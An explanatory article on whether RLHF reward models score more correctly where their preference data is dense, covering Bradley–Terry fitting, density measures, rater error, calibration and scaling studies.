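# Are reward models more correct where their training data is dense?

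## What does it mean for a reward model to be correct where its data is dense?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, usually a chatbot's replies, by how well people would judge them. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two replies is better. Developers therefore train the reward model on many such judgements, then train the other system to produce outputs that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

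People who work with reward models often assume that the scores are most reliable for the kinds of input most common in the training data. Testing this requires defining when data is dense near an input and what a score must get right to be correct.

### From comparisons to scores

A rater is a person whose judgement becomes a training label, either a paid annotator or a user who gives feedback. The rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Some interfaces use a finer scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and, from Anthropic's early work, an eight-point scale with no ties. Even with the eight-point scale, training used only which response won. The result is a preference pair, consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Language models now supply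 many of these labels, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes, but the method is the same.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Raters never supplied scores, only choices, so the fitting needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in scores:

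$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then adjusts the model to minimise the average, over all preference pairs, of the loss

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

When the preferred response already leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. When it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, so most of the training signal comes from pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and points out that adding the same constant to every response's score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

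Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the loss means matching the preference probabilities in the data, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses and 70 choose the first. The best score gap is then $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, which gives a probability of exactly 70%. The calculation does not depend on whether the 70 were right. The weighting matters when no set of scores can reproduce every probability, for instance when most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The fit then favours pairs that raters compared often over rare ones.

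Developers use a reward model's scores to train language models and to choose among their responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model to produce higher-scoring responses. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A related method, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the language model on its own top-scoring responses. All three methods apply the reward model to text that no rater has seen.

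### Three ways to measure density

Data density is the amount of training data close to a given input. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure it (by count, by distance and by direction), and they sometimes give different results.

The simplest way to measure density is to count similar examples. Pukdee and colleagues' result does this for exact pairs, weighting each pair of responses by how often the two appear together under a given prompt, regardless of which one won. Real prompts rarely repeat word for word, so in practice people group the data by topic, task type or cluster and count the examples in each group. The measured density then depends on how broad the groups are, since a dataset may contain 50,000 medical comparisons but only three about a particular drug interaction.

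Distance avoids the sorting. An embedding is a list of numbers with which a neural network represents a text or an image, arranged so that similar items lie near one another. Given the embedding $z$ of a new input, one finds the $k$ nearest training examples and averages their distances:

$$d_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(z)} \lVert z - z_j \rVert$$

A small value means dense data. Neighbouring fields already use similar measures. *ROLeR* (2024), on recommender systems, treats the distance between a user and the nearest other users as a sign of uncertainty and lowers the learned reward accordingly. In robotics, *DistAL* (2026) turns the distance between a robot's camera image and its training images into a penalty. With such a penalty, a robot could score well by staying in familiar starting positions, and may be penalised for a good recovery from a mistake if it passes through unfamiliar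 ones. The measure also depends on the embedding. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an embedding can place two distinguishable responses on the same point. The distance between them is then zero, even if the difference matters to a reader.

The measure by direction starts from the fact that a comparison carries information only about the respects in which its two responses differ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, represent each response by a vector of features, which for a language model usually means the internal values just before its last layer. Each training pair then has a difference vector $\delta_i$, the features of one response minus those of the other. Put together, these vectors form a matrix (Zhu and colleagues divide the sum by the number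 of pairs; the undivided version is easier to follow in an example):

$$S = \lambda I + \sum_i \delta_i \delta_i^{\top}, \qquad u(\delta) = \sqrt{\delta^{\top} S^{-1} \delta}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps $S$ invertible. For a new pair with difference $\delta$, $u$ is small if many training pairs differed in the same direction and large if hardly any did. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that shrinks as data is added. The derivation assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training a large reward model usually changes the features too, so $u$ is then an approximation.

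An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. The training data contains ten thousand almost identically worded prompts about how to reset a home router's password. Each comes with two accurate responses, one short and one long, and raters choose between them. The reward model then has to judge a new pair of responses to the same prompt. Both are the same length, but one includes an instruction to press the wrong button.

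The data is very dense by count, with ten thousand similar examples. It is also dense by distance, because the prompt is familiar and the new responses differ from the old ones by a word or so. Density by direction can be calculated with only two features, length and accuracy, scaled so that a typical difference is 1. Every training pair has the difference vector $(1, 0)$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the matrix $S$ is diagonal with entries 10,001 and 1. A new pair that differs only in length gets $u \approx 0.01$, but the pair that differs only in accuracy gets $u = 1$, the same as it would with no training data.

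Real datasets are rarely so lopsided, but milder versions are easy to produce. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a case where two qualities of a response, such as truthfulness and following instructions, tend to rise and fall together. If one response is better on both, the rater's choice doesn't show how much weight they give each quality. Only pairs where each response is better on one quality can show this. If the two qualities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. That share falls from half at zero correlation to about 14% at a correlation of 0.9, where a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain about 1,400 that give information about the trade-off.

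Direction comes closest to what a reward model could have learned from its comparisons, and where the measures conflict it is probably the one to believe. It still needs features in which accuracy shows up separately from length and tone. Nobody can take that for granted, and if the features blur the two together, the matrix will show good coverage where there is none. (Coverage here means how far the training data includes the comparisons on which the model will be used.)

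### Agreement with raters and correctness

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the standard definition of a reward model's "accuracy": the share of preference pairs, unseen in training, on which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, with ties counting half. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls a prediction "correct" when the chosen response scores higher. This accuracy measures agreement with raters. Correctness, in the sense that matters for trust, is the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the response that is better by the standard the raters were meant to apply. Measuring it requires reference labels, which come from a source more reliable than the ordinary rater, such as a verified answer or a careful expert.

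A reward model's agreement with raters' labels can differ from its correctness when raters make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, the raters' labels are right on 800 of them, and the reward model agrees with the labels on 900. If its 100 disagreements all fall on bad labels, the model is correct on 900 pairs. If they all fall on good labels, it is correct on 700. In this example, 90% agreement is compatible with anything from 70% to 90% correctness.

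Another complication is that the better response in a pair may not be a good one. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that every response to a prompt may be wrong. A rater who prefers the less mistaken of two false answers has labelled the pair correctly. So even if a reward model ranked every pair correctly, a high score would not show that a response is true.

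The standard of correctness depends on the task. For a factual question, it is the fact. Lambert uses the example of asking who is president of the United States, which has one right answer that anybody can look up. If only one of the two responses gives the right name, the reference label is beyond dispute.

Summaries also have a standard of correctness, though a less exact one. A summary should contain nothing the source does not support, and it should keep the main points at the requested length. A reader with enough time can check the first requirement against the source almost line by line. The second is partly a matter of judgement, and two careful readers may weigh a missing detail differently. A sensible reference label is therefore the verdict of careful readers who have checked the summary against the source, though they can also be wrong, less often than a hurried rater.

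Alongside the question about the president, Lambert poses one of taste, asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, is better. If the standard is what readers like, then the raters' preferences are the standard, and agreeing with the raters may be the same as being correct. The raters could still be an unrepresentative sample, with different tastes from the eventual readers. But few requests are purely a matter of taste. If the user also wants every sentence of the poem to begin with the letter g, whether the poem does so is a matter of fact, and raters can get it wrong.

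The argument about dense data is therefore strongest for facts, code, arithmetic, faithfulness to a source and similar matters, where a rater can approve of a bad response or reject a good one.

### Calibration

A reward model's scores also imply a degree of confidence. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.2-point difference between two responses' scores corresponds to a predicted 90% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the model is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 90% of the pairs where its confidence is 90%.

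The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap within each bin, and weights each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

For example, a reward model might be 90% confident on 60 of 100 pairs and match the rater's choice on 48 of them, or 80%. On the other 40 pairs, it might be 60% confident and match the rater's choice on 24, or 60%. Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and match rate, weighted by each group's share of the pairs, which is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

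That figure depends on treating the raters' labels as the truth. Suppose an expert checks the same 100 pairs and finds that the model picked the better response in only 36 of the 60 confident cases and, as before, in 24 of the other 40. Against the expert's labels, the error is $0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.18$, three times as large, although the model has not changed. A calibration figure is therefore informative only if we know what kind of labels it was computed from. Calibration also does not measure skill. A useless model that gave every pair a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated in the two-way version of the measure that *RewardUQ* uses, which enters each pair in both orders.

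### The assumption under test

More precisely, the assumption is that the denser the training data around a pair of responses, the more likely the reward model is to pick the better one, and the more we can trust its confidence.

Where many labelled comparisons lie nearby, a reward model can interpolate between them, and one careless label among hundreds does little harm. Far from the data, the loss does not directly constrain the scores, so the model extrapolates. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a learned reward may extrapolate wrongly where labels are scarce, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes reward models as highly uncertain, particularly on inputs far from the training distribution. Neither claim shows that the scores are correct where labels are plentiful.

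*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to stating the claim directly, remarking in passing that "the quality of the approximation depends on the local quantity of collected data". The remark is about a preference model, which takes both responses at once and outputs the probability that one beats the other, but the reasoning applies readily to reward models too. The paper defines the quantity being approximated as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other. Read strictly, then, the remark is about agreement with people. It supports a claim about correctness only if what most people prefer in situations the data covers well is in fact better.

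Some training methods rely on the assumption that reward models are more correct where their data is dense. RLHF normally subtracts a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from its starting version. Zhao explains this partly as a way to stay near the reward model's training data. Other methods lower the score of outputs that the data covers poorly.

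## What does statistics predict as data accumulates in one region?

Suppose that many raters compare the same two responses, one of which is better. Let $p$ be the chance that a rater picks the better one, and $t$ the chance that a careful expert does. A developer who collects $n$ independent labels, and takes the better response's share of the votes as an estimate of $t$, can expect a squared error of

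$$\underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{shrinks with data}} + \underbrace{(p-t)^2}_{\text{set by the labels}}$$

The first term reflects chance in which raters happened to answer. The second reflects how the raters judge, and more labels from the same kind of rater don't change it. If $p = 0.4$ and $t = 0.95$, the first term falls from 0.0096 with 25 labels to 0.000024 with 10,000, while the second stays at 0.3025.

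A reward model choosing between two responses only has to rank them correctly, so the second term does harm only when $p$ is below one half. Random rater error, meaning mistakes that differ from rater to rater, cannot push $p$ that low. Someone who judges like the expert but answers by coin toss a third of the time is still right 80% of the time, and more coin tossing would move that figure toward 50% but never below it. $p$ can fall below one half when there is shared rater error, meaning mistakes that most raters make in the same direction.

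### Majorities of labels

When raters pick the better response 70% of the time, a majority of 25 independent labels is right about 98% of the time. When they pick it 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time. With 10,000 labels it is practically never right, because the better response would need more than 5,000 votes and can expect 4,000, give or take about 50. For an odd number of labels the chance of a correct majority is

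$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}.$$

This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) state in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that, as the group grows, $P_n$ rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below one half.

Real raters differ in skill, but Owen and colleagues proved that in a very large group, only the raters' average accuracy determines whether the majority is right, so long as that average is not exactly one half. This can fail in small groups. Three raters who are right 72%, 72% and 0% of the time average 48%, yet their majority is right 52% of the time.

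The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and circumstances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Raters likewise read the same two responses, often under the same instructions. The encyclopedia gives a version of the theorem in which votes are independent only once the shared circumstances are fixed. In this version, as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

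Suppose that on 90% of the pairs in some region, each rater is right 80% of the time. On the other 10%, where a confident tone hides a mistake, each rater is right 30% of the time. Averaged over all pairs, a rater is right 75% of the time, so the original theorem would imply that the majority of a large group is almost always right. In fact, the majority of a large group would be right on about 90% of the pairs and wrong on about 10%, and adding more raters would not change that.

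The votes alone do not reveal whether the majority is right about a given pair. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, observe that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, each voter's chance of being right could be either 60% or 40%. Determining which requires outside knowledge, such as where the voters got their information. Their example is the US Senate's lopsided vote for the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which they attribute to senators relying on the same fabrications by President Johnson.

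Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that a pair in a preference dataset usually appears once, with one label. They calculate that estimating a single pair's preference rate to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, can take up to 97 labels, which they consider too expensive. A reward model therefore has to pool labels from similar pairs. Twenty-five labels on neighbouring pairs are then roughly as informative as 25 labels on one pair, which is the statistical reason to expect reward models to be more correct where their training data is dense.

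### From agreement to correctness

Suppose that a reward model matches the raters' label on a share $a$ of the pairs in a region, and that the labels are right on a share $q$. The model picks the better response when it matches a correct label. It also does so when it departs from a wrong label, since there are only two responses to choose from. If the model's mismatches are independent of the raters' mistakes, its correctness is

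$$c = aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

With agreement $a = 0.9$ and $q = 0.9$, correctness is 0.82. If $a$ stays the same and $q$ drops to 0.4, correctness drops to 0.42. With $a = 0.7$ and $q = 0.8$, correctness is 0.62, which is lower than both $a$ and $q$.

Raising agreement $a$ by one percentage point changes correctness $c$ by $2q - 1$ points, so higher agreement improves correctness only when $q$ exceeds one half. If extra data raises agreement from 0.7 to 0.9, correctness rises from 0.62 to 0.74 when $q = 0.8$, but falls from 0.46 to 0.42 when $q = 0.4$. When $q$ is one half, correctness is one half at any level of agreement.

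In practice the errors are rarely independent. The exact formula has one more term,

$$c = aq + (1-a)(1-q) + 2\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the covariance between two events, the model matching the label and the label being right. If the model mostly departs from labels that are wrong, $\kappa$ is positive and the simple formula is too pessimistic. This is what one would expect when rater errors are random, because a model can't predict which rater will slip on which pair. In the extreme case, raters are right 70% of the time on every pair and the model learns the majority view perfectly. It then agrees with only 70% of individual labels but is always correct, where the simple formula gives 58%.

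If the model instead learns the raters' mistakes more easily than their good judgements, $\kappa$ is negative. That could happen when a mistake follows a simple cue, such as length, and the correct judgement requires checking a calculation.

The value of $q$ also has to be local. In the region where raters are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs and 30% on the rest, a model with little data may not be able to distinguish the two kinds of pair. If it has learned that raters usually prefer accurate responses, it scores the accurate response higher everywhere, so it is correct on every pair and agrees with 75% of labels. With more data it learns the exception, and its correctness falls to 90% even though its agreement with held-out labels improves to 79%.

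### What the training loss recovers

Majority voting is a simplification, since a reward model fits probabilities across all its training pairs at once. Pukdee and colleagues' theorem on matching the raters' preference probabilities gives the exact objective. For two responses to a prompt, let $\omega$ be the share of labels that favour the first, and let $\hat p = \sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ be the share that the model predicts. The Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the data distribution, equals

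$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}\left[\omega \ln\frac{\omega}{\hat p} + (1-\omega)\ln\frac{1-\omega}{1-\hat p}\right].$$

Neither $C$ nor $Z$ depends on the scores. The average gives more weight to common comparisons. The quantity in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. It is zero when $\hat p = \omega$ and positive otherwise.

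Suppose that only 40% of raters choose the better of two responses. A model that predicts 40% has zero divergence from the raters' choices, while a model that gives the better response a 90% chance has a divergence of 0.75. If such comparisons make up 20% of the data, correctly favouring the better response in this way adds 0.15 to the average loss. If they make up 0.1%, it adds 0.00075, which might have little effect on training. Denser data therefore pushes the model more strongly towards the raters' view, even where that view is wrong.

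The model usually can't match every $\omega$, because it uses the same parameters for many comparisons, so errors in one region can affect its predictions in another. Suppose a very crude model has one parameter, which sets how much it favours the longer of two responses. In 9,000 training pairs, 70% of raters prefer the longer response although it is worse. In another 1,000 pairs of a different kind, 80% of raters prefer the shorter response and are right. The best single prediction is that the longer response wins 65% of the time, so the model is wrong on both kinds of pair. If it had been trained on the 1,000 pairs alone, it would have been right about them, so the raters' errors in the dense region made it wrong in the sparse one.

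The Bradley–Terry form can add error even when every label is sound. Pukdee and colleagues showed that a set of scores can represent the preferences if and only if the same preferences could have come from drawing winning and losing responses independently for each prompt. They warn that data may violate this condition when someone wrote the preferred response by editing the rejected one. They simulated two sets of preferences over 16 items, one that scores could represent and one that they couldn't. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted preference probability fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so most of the remaining difference comes from the form of the model, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

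### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues identify two conditions, besides the number of comparisons, that affect how quickly a model approaches its target. One is the margin, which is the true score gap between two responses. The model ranks a pair correctly as long as the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the true gap, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is wide.

Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons tie together the responses that the model will have to rank. Take two candidate score functions that rank those responses differently, and ask how far the functions also differ on the training comparisons. If they differ hardly at all, the data cannot say which one is right. Connectivity is the worst case over all such pairs of functions:

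$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}\,[f-g]}$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the gap that $f$ assigns to a pair, and the variance is taken over the responses to each test prompt, then averaged over prompts.

Comparisons among a fixed list of responses form a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison is a line. Suppose the responses are A, B, C and D. Raters find A and B equally good, and C and D equally good but slightly worse, by a score gap of 0.5. A developer has 10,000 comparisons. If all of them compare A with B or C with D, $\lambda$ is zero, and the data contains no evidence about whether A beats C. If ten of them compare B with C, only those ten link the two pairs, and the model will put A and C in the wrong order a little more than one time in five. If the comparisons were spread evenly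 over A–B, B–C and C–D, it would almost never do so. A wider score gap would also reduce the error. With a gap of 2, ten B–C comparisons would produce the wrong order only about once in 500 attempts.

When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the training differences, after rescaling by the variation among the test responses. This is closely related to Zhu and colleagues' measure of density by direction. The ten thousand router prompts have a connectivity of zero whenever the test responses vary in accuracy, because their own responses differed only in length.

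Both conditions appear in the theorem on accuracy. For any threshold $k > 0$, with high probability,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\Delta^{*}| \ge k\big) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2 \lambda}.$$

$\Delta^{*}$ is the true margin and $D$ is a constant. Comp grows with the model's flexibility and, for ordinary model classes, shrinks as comparisons accumulate. More data therefore reduces the penalty, but low connectivity can keep it large. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the score function that generated the labels. If that function contains a shared error, the theorem describes how fast the model learns the error.

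Pukdee and colleagues tested the two conditions in simulation. Spreading the scores apart without changing their order made learning more accurate, chiefly when data was scarce and on the pairs with the smallest original margins. Connectivity fell when the rejected responses were made extremely easy or extremely hard to tell from the preferred ones, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, and raising it did little when margins were too small. On four real preference datasets, connectivity helped explain differences in accuracy that margins alone did not.

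Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about margins using a different method. They trained a first reward model, used it to estimate the score gap of each training pair, and discarded pairs with small gaps. Models trained on the remaining pairs did better, despite having less data. To check the estimated gaps, they had GPT-4 relabel 512 pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times on more than half and matched the original labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the narrowest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40%. However, the filter selects for clear preferences, and a shared error can also produce a very clear preference. The filter would keep pairs with such an error because the first model learned from the same labels.

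### When the model of the rater is wrong

The Bradley–Terry formula is also a theory of how people choose. It treats raters as seeing the quality of each response and choosing the better one, with some noise. Suppose that they in fact add a bonus for length:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\Delta\text{quality} + b\,\Delta\text{length}\big).$$

A reward model with enough capacity and data learns to score quality plus $b$ times length, where $b$ is the bias toward length. More data does not shrink this bias. It reverses the order of a pair only when the worse response's extra length adds more to its score than the quality gap takes away, so a wide quality gap protects against a modest bias as well as against noise.

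Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether a slightly wrong theory of human choice leads to a slightly wrong reward or a disastrously wrong one. They considered demonstrations, where a system infers what a person wants by watching what the person does. Their first main result is that the reward can be badly wrong. For any dataset in a task with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed theory, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, since the demonstrator deviates from the theory at exactly the actions in the dataset.

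Their second result is reassuring, but it needs a condition. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Formally, the logarithm of the choice probability must be strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$, with constant $m$. Then

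$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{m}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*} \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^{*}$ the true one, $\pi^{*}$ the person's actual behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed behaviour. The average on the right runs over the situations that the person actually visits. A mistaken theory therefore costs most if it fails in common situations, and the bound does not shrink as demonstrations accumulate.

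Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a small spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred goal fell as the researchers shifted the assumed behaviour from near-perfect play towards what people actually did. The theorem does not cover preference pairs, and it assumes that the data would identify a unique reward if the theory of choice were right, so for reward models it is best read as an analogy. It suggests that small shared biases usually do limited damage to the scores, and that reducing the damage requires a better account of how raters choose.

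Raters can also differ in ways that the data does not record. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such unrecorded influences hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. A reward model trained on their feedback learns to give this information lower scores, although it matters a great deal to the pupils who need it. The raters are not mistaken about their own needs, so the labels are wrong only by the standard of what helps users on average.

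Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, and with all pairs compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count. In their version of this voting rule, a response's count is its average probability of beating the alternatives. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden influences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response, because the random errors then cancel. The two rankings are not guaranteed to match in general, because comparisons record who prefers what but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

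In their simulation, some options had the same value for every rater, up to 0.8. Others were worth between 1.6 and 2 to half the raters and nothing to the other half. An option worth 0.79 to everyone wins about 89% of its comparisons. The best divisive option is worth 1 on average but wins only about 55%, so the trained model scores it lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found something similar with real labels. They trained reward models on Anthropic's public dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 4% of cases. The model trained on both kinds of label, with no record of which was which, preferred it in 25%.

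Borda count may fail to select an option that wins a majority against every other option (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026). Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But every rater prefers B to C, so B has a higher average win rate than A, 70% against 60%. If the data contains each pair equally often, the fitted scores rank B first and give A only a 42% chance of beating B.

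That result depends on how often each pair is compared. If the raters' preferences stay the same but 90% of the comparisons are between A and B, with 5% for each of the other two pairs, the top-ranked response changes to A, and the same fit gives it a 59% chance of beating B.

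## Are reward models measurably more accurate where they have more data?

Reward models become more accurate as developers add comparisons, but the gains are slow, and a small dataset that resembles the test can produce a more accurate model than a much larger one that doesn't. The density assumption predicts both results. It is harder to show that density itself causes the accuracy, or that the accuracy reflects correctness rather than just agreement with raters.

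### Adding comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*) trained seven reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. The models had 160 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, which comes to a little over three points between 8,000 and 64,000. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points. Accuracy here means agreement with raters, which can't be very high on this task because even the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs.

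Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, removed human disagreement by replacing raters with a large "gold" reward model. They always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, and used the same scores to judge whether the trained reward models were correct. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. A single pass through four times as much data gave substantially better results, but repeating the same data four times gave the same result as one pass.

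Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how quickly the returns diminish. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels and then steered a language model towards better responses. The improvement in gold score followed

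$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ limits how far the language model may move from its starting version. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted much better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

The formula comes from a selection problem. Suppose the quality of responses varies like independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses and gives no information about any others. The best of $2M$ draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ above the average, so no method can gain more than that from the data. When $K$ is not the limiting factor, increasing $M$ from 1,000 to 300,000 raises this bound by only about a third.

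Random rater error doesn't change the form of the law. Aouad and colleagues proved the same ceiling for noisy Bradley–Terry labels and showed how to come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of it when $M$ is large. The method is to pick roughly $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compare every pair, and score each response by its share of wins. The derivation assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about other responses, which is false of real reward models, so the close fit is better evidence for the law than the derivation is.

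### Verified answers and matters of taste

In these three studies, the test labels came from the same source as the training labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of tests in *WorldPM*. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes as preferred. They tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on three kinds of test as the training data grew. Adversarial tests include a response with a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a polished answer to the wrong question. Objective tests have verifiable answers, mostly in mathematics, code and general knowledge. Subjective tests record the preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

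On the adversarial tests, the loss fell steadily at every model size. On the objective tests, the largest model improved on all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, including a set of science questions, and the smallest model didn't improve on any. On the subjective tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size.

Style is part of the reason, because the models relied less on length as the data grew, while some of the subjective test labels favour long answers. When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the largest model overtook the middle one on most of the subjective tests. Even then, more data did not improve the results, and they leave this as an open question.

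They also report accuracies for a follow-up experiment, in which they fine-tuned language models on three smaller preference datasets. The results for the 72-billion-parameter model, corrected for style, show how uneven the benefits of a larger dataset can be:

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verified answers | 69.9% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
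| Choices of chatbot users | 64.8% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-4 labels | 69.4% | 69.6% | 60.5% |

The largest dataset gave the best results on mathematics and on users' choices, but by far the worst on harmlessness. The three datasets also differ in content and in who labelled them, so the table does not show how much of the difference in results is due to size.

A cleaner comparison keeps the fine-tuning data the same and varies whether the model first trains on the 15 million forum pairs. With the 7,000-pair dataset, the forum data raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 points on eight objective tests and 1.2 points on three subjective ones, although accuracy on one of the subjective tests was already 98%. With the 800,000-pair dataset, the average gains shrank to 0.8 and 0.6 points.

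Whether more data helps also depends on label quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept about 26 million after curation by people and language models. In an experiment on an earlier pool of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the model. Adding curated pairs kept raising the average benchmark score, and it rose further when they restored pairs whose labels the curation had judged wrong, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. About 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model that beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

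A smaller experiment measured how much the checking matters by having the same annotators label three similar samples of pairs with different amounts of help. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain, and 74.2 under the full procedure, which required them to look up facts with a search engine and have code run. In a related test, filtering by language models without human guidance added only 0.1 points.

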